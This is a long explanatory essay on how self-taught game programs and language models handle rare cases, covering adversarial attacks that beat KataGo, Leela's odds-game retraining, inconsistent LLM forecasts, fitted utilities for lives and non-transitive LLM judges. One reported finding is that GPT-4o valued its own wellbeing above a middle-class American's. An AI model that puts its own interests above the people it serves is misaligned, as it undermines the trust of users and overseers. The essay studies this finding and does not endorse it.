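Each defence worked against the attack it was built for. The third retrained attacker still won 56 per cent of its games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. Retraining it from the 2023 attacker took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the KataGo network it beat.

By then the share of special games had grown from 0.08 per cent to a few tenths of a per cent, and the run had added about 1.26 billion positions since December 2022. At the same 50 to 100 positions per game, KataGo had played somewhere between 10,000 and 75,000 special games, and it still had the general weakness.

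One of the newer attackers got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repetition then stopped KataGo from taking its stone back. This attacker did not use circular groups. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations against the network of December 2023, but none of 200 after the developers had added its positions.

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, in which they trained KataGo against the attacker and then the attacker against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The final network won about 97 per cent of its games against the attacker it had just trained on when the network ran 300 simulations per move, and 74 per cent when it ran 8. But the last attacker, trained against this final network, won 59 per cent at 4,096 simulations. A separately trained attacker won 81 per cent at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so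 the defence made attacks harder.

After the nine rounds of training on the attacks, the final network played normal games against the 2022 version it had started from, and the older network won 66 per cent of them. The training had apparently reduced the network's general strength, which is the risk with shared parameters.

The attacks differ in where the loop lies, how large it is and which stones are inside it. To a person these are minor details, because the defence is usually to capture the stones inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. If KataGo had learned that rule, a new shape would hardly matter. It more likely learned to recognise the shapes it had trained on and similar ones. The attackers were specialised too. After its extra training, the original attacker won only 56 per cent of its games against the undefended KataGo, down from 97 per cent.

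One possible cause was the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore fail to detect that a group forms a loop. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but an attacker still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only copies of itself would rarely explore such groups. Their experiment does not rule out a weakness shared by deep networks in general, and the transformer was a weaker player than KataGo.

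The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them, so the results do not show whether current versions still have the weakness.

An equivalent outcome for the bishop would be a program that learns from a few thousand games to give a bishop a lower value behind one particular pawn chain, but still overrates it behind another. An opponent would have to find the second chain to exploit the error, but the program would not have learned that a bishop is generally worth less when pawns block it.

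### Positions and moves supplied by people

KataGo's developers had earlier used the same approach on an opening called the flying dagger, an extremely complicated sequence of moves in one corner of the board. A player has to find certain unusual moves in it to avoid a disadvantage, and KataGo had not learned to handle it well through self-play.

KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes a set of networks for which 5 to 10 per cent of the training drew on positions from human games and other outside material. Some self-play games started from these positions. Others started from a "hint" position, where the program had to give extra search to a move that might be unexpectedly good. Hints directly address the problem of underrated moves. All the results still came from KataGo's own games.

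The developers hoped the new networks would understand the opening significantly better, but did not claim the networks had mastered it. They also warned that the networks might be slightly weaker in games against other versions of KataGo, perhaps because they had to learn many shapes that rarely arise in those games. According to Wang and colleagues, other Go programs still played some variations of the opening badly despite their general strength.

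A more extreme case was a special run that trained KataGo on one famously difficult Go problem, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that about 70 per cent of the run's self-play games started from positions in this problem, many of them from solutions that people had proposed. The other 30 per cent were ordinary games, included to keep KataGo effective in normal play. The researchers were not sure at first that a program could learn the problem.

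The share of supplied positions ranged from 0.08 per cent for circular groups to 70 per cent for this problem. The number of games needed to correct a wrong value depends on how much the network has to learn and how much its existing knowledge helps.

Choosing positions by hand also requires someone to know where the weakness is. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposes a search method that makes self-play produce more "challenging" positions automatically. He suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that a program could then learn chess from scratch in hundreds of thousands of games instead of the tens of millions AlphaZero needed. If so, Kasparov's figure would be enough games to learn all of chess, not just to correct one value.

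### Leela without a knight or a queen

The chess program Leela had to adapt to play odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Its ordinary networks learned from games that began with all the pieces, so an otherwise full board with one side's knight or bishops missing was unfamiliar to them.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks played worse the more material they started without, even with Contempt turned on, a setting that makes the engine play for complications against a weaker opponent. The problem was greatest when bishops were missing. The network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weak squares that the missing bishops left among the pawns.

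This is one of the few published observations about how a self-taught program misjudges bishops. It somewhat supports Kasparov's suspicion, because the network apparently relied on a pattern from normal games when the reason for the pattern no longer applied. But the developers reported only an impression, without measurements, and the positions never arise in normal chess. The observation does not show that Leela overrates a bishop that is on the board.

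The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the original version of Leela played the training games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human play. These games gave the network the unusual starting position and an opponent that makes human mistakes, neither of which self-play had supplied.

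The retrained network started each game without a knight in an unofficial 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The engine Komodo Dragon had the best previous result that Marcogio9 cites for knight odds against grandmasters at this speed, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Eighteen games are enough to show an improvement this large, although the opponents were not the same. A contributor to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* also describes the specialised networks as much stronger than Leela with Contempt alone.

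None of these accounts gives the number of training games. The million games in the title are ones the bots had played against opponents, so they cannot be used to estimate it. The Leela example shows that retraining on the right positions can work, but not how much retraining is needed.

Some evidence suggests that the new skill carries over to odds the network wasn't trained for. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), the bot that gives a queen in return for a knight has no network of its own and uses one trained for rook odds. It scored over 86 per cent in its first 300 blitz games against strong players, mostly international masters. However, nobody had searched systematically for its weaknesses, and KataGo also looked secure until someone made such a search.

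### Fifteen billion labelled moves

A large enough general dataset might remove most errors, since KataGo's special games were only a tiny fraction of its training. Ruoss and colleagues tested this idea in chess. They took 10 million games between people on Lichess, containing about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion labels. They then trained networks to predict these evaluations without looking ahead.

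Each label in this dataset is Stockfish's estimate of the expected score, whereas AlphaZero learned from the results of single games. A single result of 1, ½ or 0 is weak evidence of whether a position is worth 0.50 or 0.53, which is why the calculation above requires hundreds of games. With Stockfish's labels, chance in the outcome of games is no longer the main obstacle, although the labels contain Stockfish's own errors.

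The largest network, with 270 million parameters, played blitz at grandmaster level against people on Lichess. In a tournament among the programs it reached a rating of 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its labels reached 2711. With a gap of 412 rating points, the network would score about 8.5 out of 100 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish.

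Making the network larger helped less and less. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. Search had a greater effect. Leela's value network reached 2418 on its own and 2858 with 400 simulations per move, and AlphaZero's rose from 1992 to 2470 with search. These programs differ in their training and in the information they receive, so comparing the same program with and without search is more reliable than comparing one program with another.

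Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their networks could not fully reproduce Stockfish's search, and suggest that better designs or training methods may be necessary. The experiment did not target a particular weakness, so it does not contradict the success of using special games to counter a known attack. But the result makes it less likely that a very large general collection of games will correct all the rare cases by itself.

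### Which version of the figure survives

"Hundreds of thousands" of games is probably too high an estimate of how long AlphaZero would keep losing to one known trick. KataGo needed a few thousand games that contained such a trick, and retraining Leela for knight odds shows that a chess program can also adapt. The estimate is reasonable if nobody sets up the relevant positions and they arise about once in a thousand games. Leela could play hundreds of thousands of games in less than a day, since Lichess' *Leela Chess Zero* put its self-play at around a million games a day in January 2024.

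The figure may be too low for a family of related weaknesses. Tens of thousands of special games did not protect KataGo against circular-group attacks in general, and the experiments do not show how many games would be enough, or whether any number would.

Kasparov's comparison with people is better supported than his number. Tseng and colleagues note that people can understand the circular attack and easily tell novices how to defend against it. A novice who has heard the explanation can apply it to a loop of any size, anywhere on the board, something KataGo had not learned to do by May 2024.

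## Contradictory judgments in language models

Language models contradict themselves far more often than chess engines do. In 2023, GPT-4's forecasts broke the rules of probability badly in 11 to 59 per cent of cases, depending on the rule, and newer forecasting systems still give contradictory answers when each question is asked in a separate conversation. The best models of 2026 are nearly consistent on problems that supply all the evidence. A model's preferences are harder to establish, because the same model can rate all lives as equal but rank them by nationality when it is forced to choose.

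### Where a language model's values come from

A language model first learns to continue text. It receives a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce

l = −log p(next word | preceding words),

averaged over an enormous collection of writing. This formula contains no value for a bishop, a house or a life. But people write about what they consider likely, fair or worth the money, and a model that predicts their sentences well has to pick up how they judge. When a user later asks for a probability or a preference, the model continues the text with an answer.

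Models can pick up human preferences that bring them no advantage. In an experiment from *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT and Qwen could take a safe payment, sometimes in a currency that people prefer. The models followed the human preference in 37.5 per cent of runs when doing so did not lower the expected value, and in 17.0 per cent when it halved the expected value.

Two equivalent chess positions have the same expected result, so a network that predicted results perfectly would give them the same value. A language model that predicted text perfectly could still give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose that people who ask online whether a party will win an election are mostly its supporters, and the usual reply is 60 per cent. People who ask whether it will fail to win are mostly its opponents, and the usual reply is 55 per cent. A model that predicted both discussions perfectly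 would give a probability of 0.60 to the party winning and 0.55 to it not winning.

Developers then tune the model on human ratings. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training makes highly scored answers more likely. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes this kind of tuning as optimising for the raters' approval. The tuning increases the average of r(x, y), the score of answer y to request x, and each score depends on one request and one answer. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 60 per cent in one conversation and gives its opposite 55 per cent in another. A rater who approves of the first answer never sees the second, so the contradiction does not lower the score. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) also notes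 that rewards for single examples do not necessarily encourage a model to work through related questions.

### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Nobody knows the probability that women will hold more than half the seats in the United States Senate in 2035, but that probability and the probability that they won't must add up to one. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used relations like this to run the kind of consistency check on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they had run on Leela. They prepared 380 questions in 1,220 variants, asked each one several times and took the median answer.

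The *negation* check measures how far the probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite are from adding up to 1. The *paraphrase* check measures the largest difference between the model's answers when the same question is worded differently.

In the *monotonicity* check, the model forecasts, for five different years, a quantity that can only move in one direction. The men's 100-metre world record, for example, can only fall. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is +1 if all five forecasts are in the right order and −1 if the order is reversed.

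*Bayes' rule* links the probabilities of two events, A and B:

P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A).

Consistent probabilities satisfy P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens. Each side equals the probability that both events happen. Fluri and colleagues asked language models for the four probabilities separately and measured inconsistency as the square root of the absolute difference between the two sides.

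They called a violation strong if its score exceeded 0.2. The table gives the share of strong violations.

| Check | Cases | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The threshold of 0.2 is stricter for some checks than for others. A strong violation of negation means that the two probabilities add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between two calculations of the probability that A and B both happen, so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough. If a model gives P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.2, P(A | B) = 0.6 and P(B | A) = 0.4, the two calculations give 0.12 and 0.20, and the score is 0.28. GPT-4's high rate of strong violations on Bayes' rule may therefore come partly from the scoring. For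 monotonicity, swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives a score of only 0.05, so the forecasts must be much further out of order to count as a strong violation.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the first three checks. The difference on Bayes' rule was only five cases out of 51, which could easily be due to chance.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so some contradictions could come from chance. To measure this, Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases, so most came from the wording.

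A gap of 0.2 between two probabilities corresponds to 0.4 on Leela's scale, where contradictions of even 0.25 were rare.

### What a contradiction costs

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.60 to an event and 0.55 to its opposite, and will buy or sell tickets at those prices. One ticket pays 1 if the event happens, and the other pays 1 if it doesn't. The forecaster buys both for 1.15 and collects 1, losing 0.15 whether or not the event happens. If the probabilities were 0.40 and 0.45, an opponent could buy both tickets from the forecaster for 0.85 and collect 1.

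A company could lose money in this way without noticing. One department asks a model how likely a new tariff is to pass, gets 60 per cent, and spends €600 on a contract that pays €1,000 if the tariff passes. Another department asks the model in a separate conversation how likely the tariff is to fail, gets 55 per cent, and spends €550 on a contract that pays €1,000 if it fails. Each purchase looks fair at the model's probability, but the company has spent €1,150 and will receive €1,000 whether or not the tariff passes.

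A set of bets that guarantees a loss for the forecaster is a "Dutch book". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can construct one exactly when the forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that some single probability distribution could produce them all. Andrews and Sarkar turn this into a measure of inconsistency, the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per unit staked:

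ℓ = max over b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to event i, and bᵢ is the opponent's stake on that event, negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1. In the example with two tickets, the total stake is 2 and the sure profit is 0.15, so ℓ is 0.15/2 = 0.075.

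In one case from their data, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall in a share price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. The first two add up to 0.7833, less than the third. If tickets that pay 1 when an event happens are priced at these probabilities, an opponent can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two events, sell a third of a ticket on the combined event, and gain 0.011 whatever the share price does.

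The measure ℓ is the smallest number for which the model's probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most ℓ. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one of the model's must be wrong by ℓ or more.

### Newer forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to several newer models. They also measured inconsistency by an opponent's guaranteed profit, but their opponent bets against a market whose price moves with each bet. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the profit is

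V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.50 and its opposite 0.60, V is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for a failure. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55 give a V of 0.023. With 0.89 and 0.01, the sum is 0.10 away from 1, as it is with 0.50 and 0.60, but V is 0.057. The opposite of an event given 0.89 should get 0.11, and anyone who insures against rare events would treat a probability of 0.01 very differently from 0.11.

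One of the models was OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On questions from prediction markets, it failed 58 per cent of negation checks and 56 per cent of paraphrase checks. It also failed 27 per cent of checks in which one event implied another, so the second had to be at least as likely. These rates are not comparable with GPT-4's, because the threshold was stricter.

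More recently, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. The test took 1,587 questions from a public forecasting benchmark and used another model to write related ones, including their opposites. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. Its probabilities for a question and its opposite should have summed to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.22 (a mean squared error of 0.047). Separate searches may have contributed to this, because a question and its opposite can turn up different articles.

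Contradictions of this kind are easy to recognise. In one example listed in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80 per cent chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026. In a separate chat, it gave a higher chance that they would close below $140, although any price below $140 is also below $150.

Other results are much better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested did very well on two checks that compared their probabilities for different outcomes of the same event. The difference may depend on whether a model sees the related questions together. Andrews and Sarkar asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events in a share's next daily return. When they put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. When they asked each question separately, an opponent could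 guarantee a profit of at least 0.1 per cent of the stake in 48 of 100 test cases. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

They also added remarks to the prompt that should not have affected the forecast. Some made the answers up to ten times as inconsistent, and even a user's comment that their phone battery was at 70 per cent had a measurable effect. This is the opposite of the error made by a context-blind value, which stays fixed even when the context matters.

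More consistent models also tend to be more accurate. Across the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 for all their checks combined, depending on the questions and the measure. The negation check alone predicted accuracy poorly, and on questions from news articles the models that did better on it were, if anything, less accurate.

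A forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with its forecasts for related questions. This improved its results on the consistency checks they had adjusted for, but did not reliably improve its results on other checks or its accuracy. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, a language model without special training removed every contradiction between related forecasts, but the forecasts' squared error rose by 4 per cent. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives an extreme case for questions with three possible answers. A system that always gives each answer a 1/3 probability of being right and a 2/3 probability of being wrong is perfectly consistent, but gives the user no information about which answer is more likely.

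### Fitting a price to a life

Preferences can conflict too, and researchers can only infer them from a model's choices, much as they inferred AlphaZero's piece values from its games. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models answer "A" or "B" to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times in each wording, and used the share of answers for each outcome as their data.

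They then fitted a utility to every outcome, a number that represents how much the model prefers it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for choices that vary. The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.5 when the averages are equal. If μ is 1.2 for x and 0.2 for y, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the values of μ and σ² that best match the observed choices.

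In larger models, a single set of utilities predicted more of the choices. Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often preferences formed a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x. The probability was below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random choices between three options.

To compare lives, they varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each country:

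U(N) = a · ln N + b.

Here N is the number of lives, a is how fast the utility grows with that number, and b is the utility of a single life. If a is the same for two countries, the model is indifferent when the ratio of the numbers is

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a).

With a = 0.5 and a difference of 1.15 between the two values of b, the ratio is about 10. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

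The exponent makes such ratios very sensitive to changes in a and b. In the invented example, lowering or raising the difference in b by 0.2 changes the ratio from 10 lives to about 7 or 15. Reducing a from 0.5 to 0.25, with the same difference in b, gives a ratio of about 100. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore produce a very large exchange rate from a modest preference between countries.

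### Does the preference survive a different question?

Khan and colleagues repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o, using the same 11 countries and presenting each pair in both orders. On a four-point scale, where the model had to prefer one country, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair. They conclude that researchers should not treat the result of one question format as a built-in bias of the model.

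They also found that reversing the order of the options on opinion surveys, or asking for the full text of an option instead of its number, often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When models compared job applicants' cover letters, their assigned role (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) significantly affected their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

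These results show that GPT-4o does not apply the fitted exchange rate everywhere, but it may still prefer some countries to others. If it were indifferent, its forced choices should balance out across both orders of presentation, yet in both studies they favoured some countries. Tuning may have encouraged the neutral answer because raters approve of it. The preference might then still affect a decision with no neutral option, such as which of two patients gets the last bed.

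Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the objection about wording and repeated their fitting in seven languages, with different phrasings, labels and typing errors, and within long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. This is good evidence that the general ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that the relative values of lives in different countries are. Suppose the utilities of all outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.5, and each new wording changes them at random by about 0.2. The correlation between two wordings is still 0.98, but a change of 0.2 can move the exchange rate in the example from 10 to 7 or 15. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the setting in which a developer deploys a model shifted the model's ranking of countries.

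The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always chose whichever came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret choosing the first option as a sign of indifference. Their utilities predicted new choices better when they averaged the two orders, which supports this interpretation. But someone who asks only once still gets a recommendation that depends on which option they typed first.

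A tester can separate a stable value from an unstable one by repeating the comparison under conditions that should make no difference, such as new wordings, both orders, other languages, a neutral option and different model settings. If five versions give exchange rates of 9, 11, 10, 8 and 12, the model has a stable and objectionable value. Rates of 10, 0.2, 3, 0.5 and 1 fall on both sides of 1 and have a geometric mean of only 1.25, so a headline about the first would be misleading. The tester should choose the versions in advance, and Khan and colleagues recommend registering such experiments before running them.

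The tester should also check that the value changes with the factors that should affect it. For example, saving more people from the same country should always have a higher utility, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) includes this check. Finally, the tester should check whether the preference affects what the model does in a practical task where nobody asks about it.

A model's objectionable value can be stable enough to pass every check for circular preferences and for answers that change with rewording. It is a contradiction only if it conflicts with a principle the model also states. Mazeika and colleagues observe that a model may deny preferring one country's population when asked directly, although its choices imply that it does, but they do not report how often this happens. The experiment by Khan and colleagues comes close to measuring this for GPT-4o, which called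 the lives equal in every comparison and then ranked them when it had to choose. Choosing to save one person over nine would also conflict with another principle a model might state, that saving more lives is better.

### Judges that go round in circles

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. They show it two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Suppose the judge prefers model A's answer to model B's, B's to model C's, and C's to A's. If the answers can be ranked by quality, at least one of these verdicts must be wrong.

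Many tests save money by comparing every model with the same opponent. The circle also makes the final ranking depend on the arbitrary choice of that opponent, so each model can come first, second or last even though the judge's verdicts stay the same. With A as the opponent, the order is C, A, B. With B it is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge in all four groups of models tested. These circles were generally more common when the models were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more of them, and its rate hardly depended on which models it was comparing. A judge that cannot tell which answer is better probably falls back on something else, such as position. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found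 that GPT-4o favoured answers that came earlier. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that trying six different prompts to reduce circles brought only limited improvement.

These findings are compatible with the low rate of circular preferences that Mazeika and colleagues report. Their list includes both a new kayak and an asteroid impact, and a model can easily rank such different outcomes consistently. Two good answers to the same question are much closer in value, and developers most need a judge for close cases like these.

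### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models are usually more consistent than small ones. GPT-4o produced fewer circular verdicts than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), researchers inferred how much models would pay for features of a hotel room. The smaller models depended so heavily on the order of the options that the researchers could not fit prices to the models' choices. The larger models had the same bias, but it was weaker.

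Among strong models, size and age are poor predictors of consistency. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on their share-price questions. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities was typically wrong by about 20 percentage points or more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more consistent than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency.

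Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a rule that connects a direct answer with an answer in steps:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z),

where the sum runs over all possibilities z. For example, a model reads a news source's record and has to judge whether its latest report is true. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent chance that the source is careful, and a 90 per cent chance that the report is true if so, or 40 per cent if not. The answer in steps is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the model answers 0.80 when asked directly, it contradicts itself.

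Potash asked for each probability in a separate call and measured the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. On this scale, the gap between 0.75 and 0.80 is 0.29. For some problems, he also used three wordings to distinguish intermittent gaps from persistent ones.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
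| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it comes from a subset of the problems and gives more weight to large gaps. With only 90 problems, the order in the middle of the table is uncertain.

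The two most consistent models gave answers that differed from their own stepwise answers by less than 2 percentage points on average, and they also wrote the least while reasoning. Models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not show that longer reasoning makes them less consistent. Potash also compared the same model's answers to different wordings of a problem, and longer reasoning did not make those answers more consistent.

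Gemini and GLM had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly varied around consistent values, so averaging several of them would reduce its gap. Gemini's gaps persisted when the wording changed, and asking again would not remove them.

All seven models did well when a generated problem stated every probability, with average gaps of 0.055 or less. The gaps were largest for verbal descriptions that required several linked inferences, where the average reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku. Within every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, so a user who doesn't know the right answer can still use a contradiction as a warning.

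## Rare facts in language models, and how many examples teach them

Language models answer questions about a fact more reliably when their training text stated it many times. In one large test of Wikipedia facts, the best models of 2025 had stored nearly all of them but often failed to produce the rarer ones when asked. The number of examples needed to change a model varies widely. Training on about 400 sentences corrected one kind of mistake in an older model. Training on a few thousand pieces of insecure code made some newer models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

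### How often the training text states a fact

A sentence such as "Dante was born in Florence" contains the whole answer, unlike the result of a single chess game, but a language model usually has to see it many times to learn the fact. Each exposure raises the probability of "Florence" in that context only slightly, and training on billions of other sentences keeps changing the same parameters. The model also can't infer Dante's birthplace from other facts, because birthplaces follow no simple pattern.

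Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. These counts are rough, because in a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

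Two results count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a set of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which it had mostly got wrong already.

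Collecting more web text would probably not help much, because different collections tend to repeat the same facts. Document counts from five collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with one another. Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend that a model might need 10¹⁵ parameters to do well on rare facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same link between frequency and recall in the open model OLMo, where it appeared early in training and grew stronger.

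### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Results from newer models suggest that the estimate of 10¹⁵ parameters was too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, without web search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text preceding it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

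GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered immediately, and 11 to 12 per cent when they reasoned in writing first.

Rarity mainly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited. Reasoning reduced this difference from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

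Part of the gap between storage and recall probably comes from the definitions. A model has to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but has to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of success on each test and question, it would appear to have stored 99 per cent of the facts and to know 66 per cent. Answers about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect should be smaller. The results with reasoning are better evidence for the distinction. Models designed to reason recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had missed, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored.

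Wikipedia is also a favourable test, because developers are likely to prioritise it in their training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review that also covers research on specialised, cultural and recent knowledge, concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare facts.

### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

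Researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and argue that ordinary training produces such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes.

Suppose the text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two people who each appear only once. Statements about people who appear only once therefore make up 20 per cent of the total. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new.

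If a model imitates the source well, about 20 per cent of its birthday statements will also be about people whose birthdays were not in its training data. It can only guess those dates, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time, so nearly all of these statements will be wrong. The number of birthdays that appeared once, here two, indicates how many others are missing, even if the model has memorised those two.

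Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. With at least 99 per cent probability, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model and the training text give the answers that the model rates as likely.

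If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the error rate the formula guarantees is about 18 per cent for 100 million examples but less than 8 per cent for a million, and it guarantees nothing for the ten statements above. *Innovation* (2026) describes a related limit in an earlier version of the result, which could also become uninformative for very large training texts without a further assumption about probabilities.

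The result applies to base models, which have learned only to imitate text. Training keeps their δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't imitate the text. Later tuning could therefore teach a model to decline to answer.

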